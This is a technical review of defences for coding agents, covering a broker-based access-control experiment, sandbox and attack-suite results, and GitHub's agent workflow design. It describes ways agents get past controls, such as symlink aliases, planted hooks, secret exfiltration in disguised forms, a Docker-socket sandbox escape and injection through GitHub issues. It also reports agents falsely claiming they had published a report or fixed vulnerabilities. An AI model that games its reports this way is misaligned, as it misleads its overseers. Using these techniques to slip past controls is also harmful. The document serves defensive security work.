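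The experiment assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely. This gives the attacker more power than fully misleading the model would, because the attacker also controls the harness and any code the agent runs, knows the security policy and can plant files in the project beforehand. The attacker does not control the kernel, the policy or the person who answers approval requests.

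### Why checking a name is not enough

Suppose a rule forbids the agent to read `surprise.txt`, and `lunch.txt` is a symbolic link to that file. When the agent tries to open `lunch.txt`, a simple checker compares that name with the forbidden one, finds no match and allows the request. The kernel then follows the link and opens `surprise.txt`, so the agent reads the forbidden file.

A hard link would have the same effect, as would asking for `SURPRISE.TXT` on a Mac that ignores capitalisation. Even a checker that follows links can be wrong if someone changes the link between the check and the read, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which the program gets a stable reference to the file early and uses it for everything else, so that later changes to the file's name have no effect.

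Commey finds the same gap in four other places:

- An allowlist approves a command's name, but the arguments determine what the command does.
- A rule permits Git to run in a folder, but Git decides which configuration applies there.
- A sandbox lets the agent write a project file, but another tool later runs that file as a program.
- A person approves a request, but what the request refers to changes before the agent uses the approval.

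### How ZTAC handles a request

ZTAC runs the agent in a kernel sandbox called a cell. The agent can load its own software there, but it can't read the project's contents, open a network connection or start another program. To do any of these things, it has to send a request to a broker, a separate program outside the cell. The broker handles each request in six stages:

1. It checks a digital signature to establish which agent sent the request, and rejects copies of earlier requests.
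2. It works out which file, program or network destination the request refers to. In the party example, `lunch.txt` becomes `surprise.txt`.
3. It applies the policy to that object and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
4. If it holds the request, it shows the person the real object. An approval covers one use of that exact request and expires after ten minutes.
5. It carries out the request. For a file read, it first checks that it has reached the same file it approved.
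6. It records what happened in a signed log.

The broker can start programs such as Git and Python for the agent, and each runs in a sandbox generated from the same policy. These sandboxes are stricter than the broker. If a rule would make the broker ask a person for approval, the sandbox blocks the action, because a running program can't request approval. The programs also have no network access and can't start other programs.

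### How Commey tested the controls

The test machine held a small Python project with a password file, another agent's project, and a home folder with a login key. Each secret was a unique string, so Commey could search the agent's output and the network logs for it. Commey judged whether each attack had succeeded by its actual effect, such as a changed file or a new commit, and not by the broker's own account of what it had blocked.

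Commey scripted the attacks rather than relying on a model to carry them out. The experiment therefore tests the strength of the controls separately from how easily a model is misled, and its results do not estimate how often real attacks succeed.

The allowlist in the experiment restricted file paths, Git commands and network hosts, with no approval requests. The command sandbox did not confine the agent itself. It let programs read anything and write to the project and a temporary folder, but blocked their network access.

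| Type of attack | Number | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Delayed execution | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
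| Actions by the agent's own process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

The results are numbers of successful attacks, except in the last column. All 74 attacks succeeded with direct access, which confirms that each one works when nothing stops it.

The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist had missed. In some of these, the attacker's code ran but couldn't affect anything outside the sandbox, and Commey counted the attack as blocked. That is a fair way to test whether a sandbox limits damage, but it would be too generous for a no-execution policy, which fails as soon as the attacker's code runs.

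The totals also make the simpler controls look somewhat worse than they are. These controls had no signatures, no approvals and no confinement of the agent's own process, so they were bound to fail against the 21 attacks in the last three categories. The attacks by the agent's own process also assume that the attacker controls the harness, which prompt injection alone doesn't normally make possible. ZTAC still did far better when all 21 attacks are excluded. It failed to stop 2 of the remaining 53, compared with 45 for the allowlist alone and 35 for the allowlist with the command sandbox.

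Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret to a permitted destination in a form that its scanner didn't recognise. Commey included them to show the limits of the system's guarantee.

Whether the 14 held attacks succeed depends on the reviewer. In the experiment, nobody answered the approval requests, so none of these attacks succeeded. When Commey removed the approval step, 13 succeeded. Approving every request would therefore remove much of ZTAC's advantage, and people approve most permission requests. But ZTAC does give the reviewer accurate information. A reviewer asked about `lunch.txt` would see that the agent wanted to read `surprise.txt`.

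### Delayed execution

Neither the allowlist nor the command sandbox stopped any of the eight delayed-execution attacks. Each attack planted an editor task, an agent hook, a disguised Git repository or a Python environment with a replaced interpreter. The command sandbox didn't help because it let the agent write to the project and did not cover the developer's own tools.

Commey acted as the developer and ran the relevant tool for the disguised repositories and the Python environment. For the editor tasks and the hook, which made up five of the eight attacks, Commey only checked that the harmful settings were in the right file. Those five results therefore assume that the developer later opens the project and trusts it.

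ZTAC held five of the eight attacks for review and blocked the other three, depending on how the agent tried to write the file. The broker held direct requests, while the sandbox refused the same kind of write from a Python script.

This success depends on ZTAC's list of files that other tools run, and some files can't usefully go on it. If an agent changes a test or a build file, the developer will run the change during normal work, and Commey acknowledges that someone has to review the change to judge whether it is safe.

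### Replays of ten known incidents

Ten of the attacks reproduce incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, including GitSpawn and a write through a link that affected six coding assistants. The allowlist alone failed to stop all ten, and the allowlist with the command sandbox failed to stop six. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

Commey reproduced how each incident worked but did not run the affected products. The command sandbox stopped the GitSpawn replay because Git ran inside it. In the real products, the harness ran Git outside the sandbox, so the sandbox would not have helped. The modelled sandbox also blocked the connection to Docker's socket, but in the real incident an agent used that connection to escape the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

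The model is too weak in other respects. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that Codex keeps the `.git` folder read-only inside a writable project. This protection is designed to prevent changes to Git's configuration, which one of the six successful replays rewrote. The command sandbox results are therefore best read as a rough guide to that type of control, and they don't predict how any particular product would perform.

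### Which defences did the work

Commey also removed ZTAC's defences one at a time, or in pairs where they overlapped, and repeated the attacks.

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval step | 18 |
| Sandbox around the agent itself | 10 |
| File rules in the sandboxes for programs | 7 |
| Identifying the real file before deciding | 5 |
| Git restrictions and program sandboxes together | 5 |
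| Request signatures | 3 |
| Strict checks on network destinations | 3 |

Removing any other control let at most two more attacks succeed. The paper's central idea, identifying the real object before deciding, accounts for fewer blocked attacks than the approval step or the sandbox around the agent. But these defences rely on each other. Without that identification, a harmlessly named link to a protected file would not trigger an approval request.

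The figures also show the value of overlapping controls. Removing the Git restrictions alone let one more attack succeed, and removing the program sandboxes alone let two succeed. Removing both let five succeed, because either control alone had been enough to stop some of the attacks. A defence whose removal makes no difference in such a test may therefore still be useful if another one fails.

### Flaws in ZTAC itself

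While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had missed. Seven were gaps between names and objects, such as an approval that stayed valid after the thing it covered had changed. The eighth was an ordinary bug that stopped Git from showing differences between files.

Commey fixed all eight before producing the published results and added a test for each. This is good practice, but it means ZTAC's score comes partly from attacks it had already been repaired to withstand. Commey writes that extending the suite kept turning up new aliases, so an attacker would probably find some too. A developer who adds a few path checks to an ordinary harness is unlikely to do better than Commey, who set out to close this gap and left it open seven times.

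### What ZTAC costs

Commey tested normal use with 46 single operations, such as editing a file, running Python tests or making a commit. ZTAC completed 43, with 8 approval requests, or about one for every six operations. The three that failed were starting another program from Python, creating a Python environment and reading the password file from Python. The allowlist completed all 46, with or without the command sandbox.

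ZTAC did worse on longer tasks, completing four of seven workflows. It failed at creating a Python environment, at running a build that starts other programs, and at one common way of committing edited files. The build failure is the most serious for a coding agent, because build tools and test runners routinely start other programs. Commey explains that allowing this safely would require a guarantee that every program stops before the request ends, so that none can interfere with the next request.

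ZTAC adds little delay. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. A model usually needs much longer than that to choose its next action. However, the broker handles one request at a time, so one agent's slow program delays every other agent using the same broker.

A broker can also leak information in its replies. Roy considered using a broker to build software whose source files the agent must not read. If the broker reported only success or failure, the agent could not correct its mistakes, but passing on the compiler's error messages could reveal lines of the protected files. Roy concluded that the filter on the broker's replies would be the real security control.

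### Limits of the evidence

The experiment comes from a preprint by a single author, Commey, who designed both ZTAC and the attacks. Commey has published the code and raw results, so other researchers can repeat the tests. All the tests used one small Python project on one Mac. There is no Linux version, and the program sandboxes would be hard to move to Linux because Linux's Landlock can't exclude particular files inside a folder it allows.

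Commey also did not connect ZTAC to a real coding agent, so the results don't show how a model would respond to refusals and held requests, or whether users would tire of the approval prompts. In the tests of normal use, a simulated reviewer approved everything.

### What a read-only workspace would change

None of the configurations made the whole project read-only, so the experiment does not directly test the second of the three controls. But Commey's descriptions of the attacks show which ones need to change the project. The table below gives estimates, based on those descriptions, of what would happen if an operator used the allowlist and command sandbox and also made the project read-only. The estimates are for an agent with no other, writable path to the same files.

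| Type of attack | Successful without a read-only project | Likely effect of a read-only project |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed execution | 8 | All 8 fail |
| Running programs | 12 | 3 fail, because they commit code, plant a build workflow or change Git's configuration |
| Misuse of approvals | 6 | At least 4 fail, because they end in a commit |
| Actions by the agent's own process | 10 | At least 1 fails, a direct write to the project |
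| File access | 7 | None fail, because they read secrets or write through links to files elsewhere |
| Network | 8 | None fail |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | Probably none fail |

By this estimate, about 16 of the 56 successful attacks would fail, leaving about 40. Four other attacks that run programs also write to the project, but only as a step towards reading a secret. The command sandbox lets programs read those secrets anyway, so the attacker could skip the write.

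Mounting the project read-only would have a larger effect on the ten replayed incidents. Of the six that got past the command sandbox, five have to write to the project and would fail. The sixth writes through a link to a file outside the project and would still succeed. But this again depends on how Commey built the replays. In the GitSpawn replay, the agent writes the malicious Git setting itself, whereas in the real attack the setting came with the folder, so a read-only mount would have left it in place.

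These estimates support a narrow version of premise 3. A read-only project would prevent every delayed-execution attack in this suite without relying on a list of dangerous files, but it would do almost nothing to stop the theft of secrets.

### Independent tests

Li tested the actual Codex sandbox on 28 commands designed to change a project, eight targeting Git's own files and 20 targeting ordinary ones. In read-only mode, none of the commands made a lasting change. In the mode that allows writing, Codex blocked all eight changes to Git's files and allowed the 20 ordinary changes, as intended. This is good independent evidence that a read-only project prevents an agent from planting files. The protection works only while the sandbox is on, and Codex's allow rules would have switched the sandbox off for 15 of the 28 commands.

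In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a similar combination of controls with a live model. The controls were a guard that checks the model's requests, a sandbox with read-only mounts over protected files and no network access, and a mediator outside the sandbox that sends approved network requests. Their larger experiment had 300 runs.

| Controls | Attacks that caused harm | Normal tasks completed |
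|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm but also blocked every normal task that needed the network. The mediator made those tasks possible again, but it also allowed secrets to be stolen through a permitted destination, the same weakness that defeated ZTAC. In both remaining leaks, the agent sent a secret in a form that the check did not recognise.

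A smaller test supports Commey's point about names. When the agent wrote to a protected file under another name, the write succeeded with no controls and with the guard alone, but the sandbox blocked it. Another test used a different sandbox that made most of the project read-only and turned off the network. None of 12 attacks caused harm, compared with 10 of 12 when neither the guard nor the restrictive sandbox was in place. Because the sandbox imposed both restrictions, the result doesn't show how much making the project read-only contributed.

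These experiments used one local model and a few tasks the researchers wrote themselves, with each task repeated only twice. They show that the weaknesses are real, but the percentages would probably differ for other models and tasks.

Singh and Srinivasa also tried checking both the content and the destination of each outgoing message. Their first version accepted only exact wording and rejected harmless messages because their line breaks differed. After each refusal, the agent claimed it had published the report. A more flexible version blocked both attacks and delivered both legitimate messages. But it permitted only one fixed public report to one destination, which would be too restrictive for most coding tasks.

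## Separating reading, building and changing

Controls that stop attacks can also stop useful work. Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox prevented all observed harm but blocked half of the normal tasks, and Commey's system could not run a build that starts other programs. An operator should know what work a ban would block before forbidding an agent to run or write anything. Dividing the task can reduce the amount of work blocked, because few steps need every ability at once.

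### What agents gain from running code

The best evidence on how much agents lose when they can't run code comes from program repair, where the loss looks small. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects with tests for judging each fix. Each agent attempted every bug under each of five rules, from no execution to unlimited execution, for 3,000 attempts in total. Under the strictest rule, the researchers told the agent in its prompt not to run tests or project scripts, and they left the project's dependencies uninstalled. The agent could still read, search and edit files.

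| Agent and model | Bugs fixed without execution | Bugs fixed with unlimited execution | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 56% to 62% | 48% to 54% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74% | 1% to 14% | 0% to 8% |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10% | 10% | 26% to 68% | 43% to 67% |

None of the differences in bugs fixed was statistically significant, but each comparison covered only 100 bugs, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Only one of the six comparisons passed a test of whether the two rules were equivalent to within five percentage points.

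Claude Code did not fully obey the ban and completed slightly more than one test run for every two bugs. The researchers therefore reran it on 100 of the bugs with the harness blocking test commands. It then fixed 63 percent, compared with 67 percent when it could run anything.

Execution helped so little partly because the agents could usually find the fault by reading. On bugs they fixed both with and without execution, Claude Code and Codex edited a correct file more than 95 percent of the time in each condition. The agents' own tests were also poor at exposing bad repairs. Of the bugs that Claude Code tested but failed to fix in either condition, 81 percent had a repair that passed at least one of its test runs and then failed the official tests. For Codex, the figure was 100 percent.

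An unfamiliar library may be harder than the tasks in SWE-bench, which use well-known projects such as Django and come with bug reports that already describe what is wrong. Lin and colleagues found little sign that the models had memorised the fixes, but they caution that execution may matter more for security flaws that show up only in a running program.

The evidence on vulnerability-finding agents is thinner, but it suggests that execution matters more for them. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of cooperating agents on three sets of security tasks and reports a success rate of over 60 percent at exploiting flaws. It also tests the system with parts removed and concludes that feedback from execution is critical. However, the system runs code only to exploit a flaw it already suspects, so this is better evidence about exploiting flaws than about noticing them. A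 newer result shows how capable such agents have become. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) cites a success rate of 84.5 percent for Claude Code with GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The figure doesn't show how much the agent depended on execution, because there was no comparison run in which it couldn't run code.

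An agent that reviews code only by reading it will probably do so less well than one that can also run it. According to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), automatic analysis of source code can cover paths that no test exercises, but it raises false alarms and misses flaws that only a particular input reveals. Models that judge code by reading it make both kinds of error too, and their verdicts vary with the prompt. Models are also poor at predicting exactly what a program will do. In *CodeAlchemy*, Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict the recorded steps of a program without using tools, and it got the whole record right in 5.6 percent of 1,050 tasks. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard tasks, and a single wrong line counted as a failure.

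It seems that an agent can find suspicious code by reading but often needs to run something to confirm the suspicion. He and colleagues separate these tasks in their system. The agents that look for vulnerabilities have tools for browsing code and security documentation, and other agents run the attacks in an isolated container.

None of these studies measured what an agent loses when it can't write files. The loss may be small, since an agent can return a patch as text for something else to apply.

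### AI Now's recommendation

The AI Now Institute's advice to organisations with safety-critical operations has four parts. No agent should take in untrusted data if any of these conditions holds:

- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- It has access to a security-critical environment, including its host machine, configuration files and remote services.
- An automated pipeline processes its output without sanitising it.
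- Its output informs security or safety-critical decisions.

The institute admits that following this advice has drawbacks. Stopping an agent from running commands often degrades useful functions, such as large automated tasks. Requiring a person to approve every action defeats the purpose of automation, and the institute doesn't consider it a safe compromise either, because of approval fatigue.

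Taken literally, the last condition would rule out most security reviews, because a developer asks for a review to decide whether to use the library. That is too strict for ordinary development, where the likely alternative is to install the library without a review. The conditions about execution and pipelines are more useful as design rules. They concern what one agent can do and where its output goes, so an operator can largely meet them by dividing the work between agents and ordinary programs.

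### An unknown library in three stages

Suppose the developer wants to review the downloaded library, build it and fix a bug in it. The table gives one way to divide the task.

| | Reading | Building | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mounts | The library, read-only, with symbolic links disabled | A copy of the library and its dependencies, with a disposable layer for writes | The read-only library for the agent, and a clean copy for the job that applies the patch |
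| Tools | A text reader and a search tool that can't start programs | A shell, a compiler and a test runner | The same reading tools for the agent, and Git for the job |
| Network | The model provider only | None | The model provider for the agent, and the developer's code server for the job |
| Credentials | None, because a proxy outside adds the model key | None | A token that lets only the job write to one repository |
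| Output | A report in a fixed form | Logs and test results | A patch, which becomes a commit after review |

**Reading.** An ordinary download program puts the library in an empty folder. The developer then starts the harness in a different folder, so that it doesn't load the library's notes and settings, and gives the agent the library as material to read.

Even a fully misled model can't run the payload, because none of its tools can start a program. Code in the library won't run automatically either, as long as the harness doesn't load the library's settings or run Git on it. PDFs and images should go to a separate converter in its own sandbox, not to the text reader. The agent also can't plant a file that runs later, because it can't change the library and has nowhere else to write. But anything the library's author planted is still there, so the developer should not open the folder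 in an editor afterwards.

**Building.** The build requires downloading other packages, but the library's code should not run with a network connection. A separate job therefore downloads the packages first, with their install scripts switched off. Some package managers run a package's code to find out its dependencies, so this job should use prebuilt packages where possible and run in its own disposable machine. The operator then copies everything to the build machine, which has no network connection.

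Some libraries will fail to build this way because their build scripts download something. The developer can inspect the missing file, add it to the download list and start again. Restarting need not be slow if the setup is reused. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) prepared each repository and its Python environment once as read-only layers. They discarded only the writable layer on top between runs, so they did not have to download or install anything again.

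Their experiment also suggests that the building agent doesn't need many tools. They tested agents with the usual set of tools, with a shell plus reading tools, and with only a tool for executing code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points for both Claude Code and Codex. The harness can therefore stay outside the building machine and send commands to it through one tool. The agents could run code in all three setups, so the experiment doesn't show how a ban on execution would affect their performance.

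In the building stage, both chosen and automatic execution may succeed, but the payload runs in a machine with no credentials or network connection. Delayed execution fails if the operator copies out only the logs and test results, then deletes the machine. If the developer also copies out the compiled library and runs it on their own computer, any malicious code in it could run there.

Letting an agent control the build conflicts with AI Now's first condition, because the agent can run code and reads logs that the library's author can influence. A fixed script can handle a simple build without an agent. An agent is much more useful when the build fails and someone has to work out why. An ordinary developer can reasonably accept the risk of using one in a disposable machine, but a company that makes control software for a power station probably should not.

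**Changing.** The agent returns its patch as text, listing the lines to remove and add. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it can often write a good patch without running anything. A new building machine applies the patch to a clean copy of the library and runs the tests, and a person reads the patch. A separate job that involves no model then commits the approved patch to the developer's repository. That job holds the write token, so it must never run the library's code, including its tests, because malicious code could use the token.

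Testing the patch independently is worthwhile even when nobody is attacking. In *VulnBump* (2026), Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues at Snyk had agents attempt 307 upgrades of vulnerable dependencies in 43 real repositories. The researchers checked each upgrade in a fresh container to confirm that the dependencies resolved, a new scan no longer found the vulnerabilities, the project built, and every test that had passed before still passed. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, working without Snyk's scanner, failed 124 upgrades. In 107 of these the vulnerability was still there, and in 70 of those 107 Claude Code had claimed to have fixed it.

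Snyk sells both the scanner and the agent that scored highest, so its ranking of products needs independent confirmation. The false claims are informative whichever product is best. A script that only installed Snyk's recommended version passed 46.9 percent of the upgrades, so some of them didn't need an agent.

VulnBump measured unintentional mistakes, but a hostile library can contain tests that pass whatever the patch does. The developer therefore also needs checks from outside the library, such as a scanner or their own tests.

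Chosen execution fails in this stage because the model can only return text. Automatic execution fails if the job makes its own clean clone and ignores any hooks or settings from the library. Delayed execution is the serious danger, since the stage exists to deliver code that people will later run. The job can reject patches that touch editor tasks, agent settings or build workflows, but only a careful review can catch a backdoor in ordinary source code. Backdoors were also the easiest harm to achieve in the *Trojan Horse* experiments. A short patch at least gives the reviewer much less to read than the whole library.

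### Hostile text in the first report

The reading agent's report is untrusted, because it is based on text the attacker wrote. Suppose the reading agent concludes from the Friendly Fire README that `security.sh` is a necessary part of the build. The agent can't run the script, but it can list it in the report under "build steps". The building agent then takes the attacker's suggestion as an instruction from the reading agent and runs the script. Forged approvals in conversation summaries work in much the same way, because text passed from one model to the next no longer shows who really wrote it.

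Giving the report a fixed form removes some opportunities for this. If each dependency is listed as a name and a version number, and each suspected flaw as a file, a line and a category from a list, an ordinary program can reject entries that don't fit. Review by a second model is a weaker check than this. In He and colleagues' system, a critic agent reviews each suspected vulnerability before the other agents try to exploit it, which should reduce false alarms. But the critic can browse the same code, so a hostile author could try to mislead both the critic and the agent that reported the flaw.

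The form can't exclude every harmful entry, because a build command has to be text that something will run. The operator's best protection is to prevent the report from changing the next stage's mounts, network access or credentials. If the report lists internet access as a build requirement, the developer should be asked about it, and the connection should stay closed until they answer. A misleading report can still start a payload in the build machine, but the design already assumes that will happen.

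The same applies to the building stage's logs, which the agent may read while it writes the patch. The developer also reads the report, and if that report falsely describes the library as safe, the developer may install it on their own computer without these protections.

### When a stranger starts the agent

In the examples so far, a developer decides to download something. On a public project, a stranger can start the process by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Many projects use GitHub Actions, a build service that runs automated jobs when such events occur, and some of those jobs now start an AI agent to sort issues or review code. The attacker can choose the text the agent is given and when it runs, usually with nobody watching.

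The machine that runs these jobs is called a runner, and it often holds data an attacker would want. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action runs with the same level of trust by default. A misled agent can therefore interfere with tool servers, read authentication secrets and contact any host.

According to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, Novee Security showed at the August 2026 conference that a single untrusted issue could compromise automated workflows that used coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which ran default configurations, so the flaws are hard to blame on careless customers.

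SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes two problems with Claude Code. Hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could cause code to run on the runner, potentially exposing API tokens and letting the attacker modify the repository. A later flaw let an attacker steal data by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10, and Codex was also vulnerable. Both articles are second-hand accounts of Novee's work, so they are better evidence of what went wrong than of how easily an attacker could repeat it.

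The underlying cause was that a stranger's text reached an agent with abilities the stranger should not have had. Sorting issues requires few abilities. An agent could receive the text of one issue and return a label from a fixed list, and an ordinary job could then apply that label. If the agent had no shell, no secrets and no other output, an attacker who fully misled it could only make it choose the wrong label.

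Reviewing a pull request also requires running the project's tests. An ordinary job with no access to secrets can run them on a disposable machine, and the agent can then read the proposed change and the test log. The agent's review comment should go through the same kind of check as a patch, since a comment on a public project can reveal anything the agent has read.

### GitHub's design

GitHub Agentic Workflows is built along these lines. Its designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the permitted ones, so they keep all secrets away from it. The agent runs in a container, and its internet traffic passes through a firewall. One trusted container holds the key for the model provider and forwards the agent's requests, while another starts the tool servers and holds their credentials.

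GitHub lets the agent run programs because coding work needs compilers, interpreters and scripts, and it describes a trade-off between security and usefulness. Installing these tools again in the container would duplicate existing setup work and require the firewall to allow more destinations. GitHub instead mounts the runner's whole file system read-only, covers selected folders with empty temporary ones, and starts the agent inside that view. The agent can use the installed programs but cannot alter them.

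A separate job makes any changes to the project. The agent's own job has only minimal read permissions, and GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository. The agent can ask to create an issue, a comment or a pull request, and the system stores the request until the agent has finished. The system then checks that the workflow's author permitted that kind of change, applies a limit on the number of changes, such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted content before the separate job makes the change.

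GitHub's design puts reading and building in one container and separates only changing. Malicious code can still run, either automatically or because the agent chooses to run it, but the design limits the harm it can do. This would probably have reduced the damage from the flaws Novee found, because code running beside the agent would have had no tokens to steal and could not have changed the repository directly. An attacker might still have stolen data through Hugging Face if the firewall allowed that site.

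The check for secrets may also miss a secret in an unfamiliar form, as similar checks did in the tests by Commey and by Singh and Srinivasa. GitHub keeps its own credentials out of the agent's container, so the main concern is confidential material in the repositories the agent can read. In March 2026, GitHub was planning controls based on whether a repository is public or private. GitHub's description of the design includes no results from attack tests, so it is still unclear how well the design withstands a determined attacker.

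Workflow authors can also weaken the separation by allowing pull requests from forks, the personal copies from which outsiders normally propose changes. By default, a workflow that responds to pull requests ignores those from forks. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* shows how to allow all forks but advises caution. This restriction applies to pull requests, whereas the attack Novee demonstrated came through an issue.

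GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, and that whether anyone reviews a change depends on the configuration. With automatic merging, a misled agent could submit a pull request containing a backdoor, and a separate, properly authorised job could merge it without anyone reading the code.
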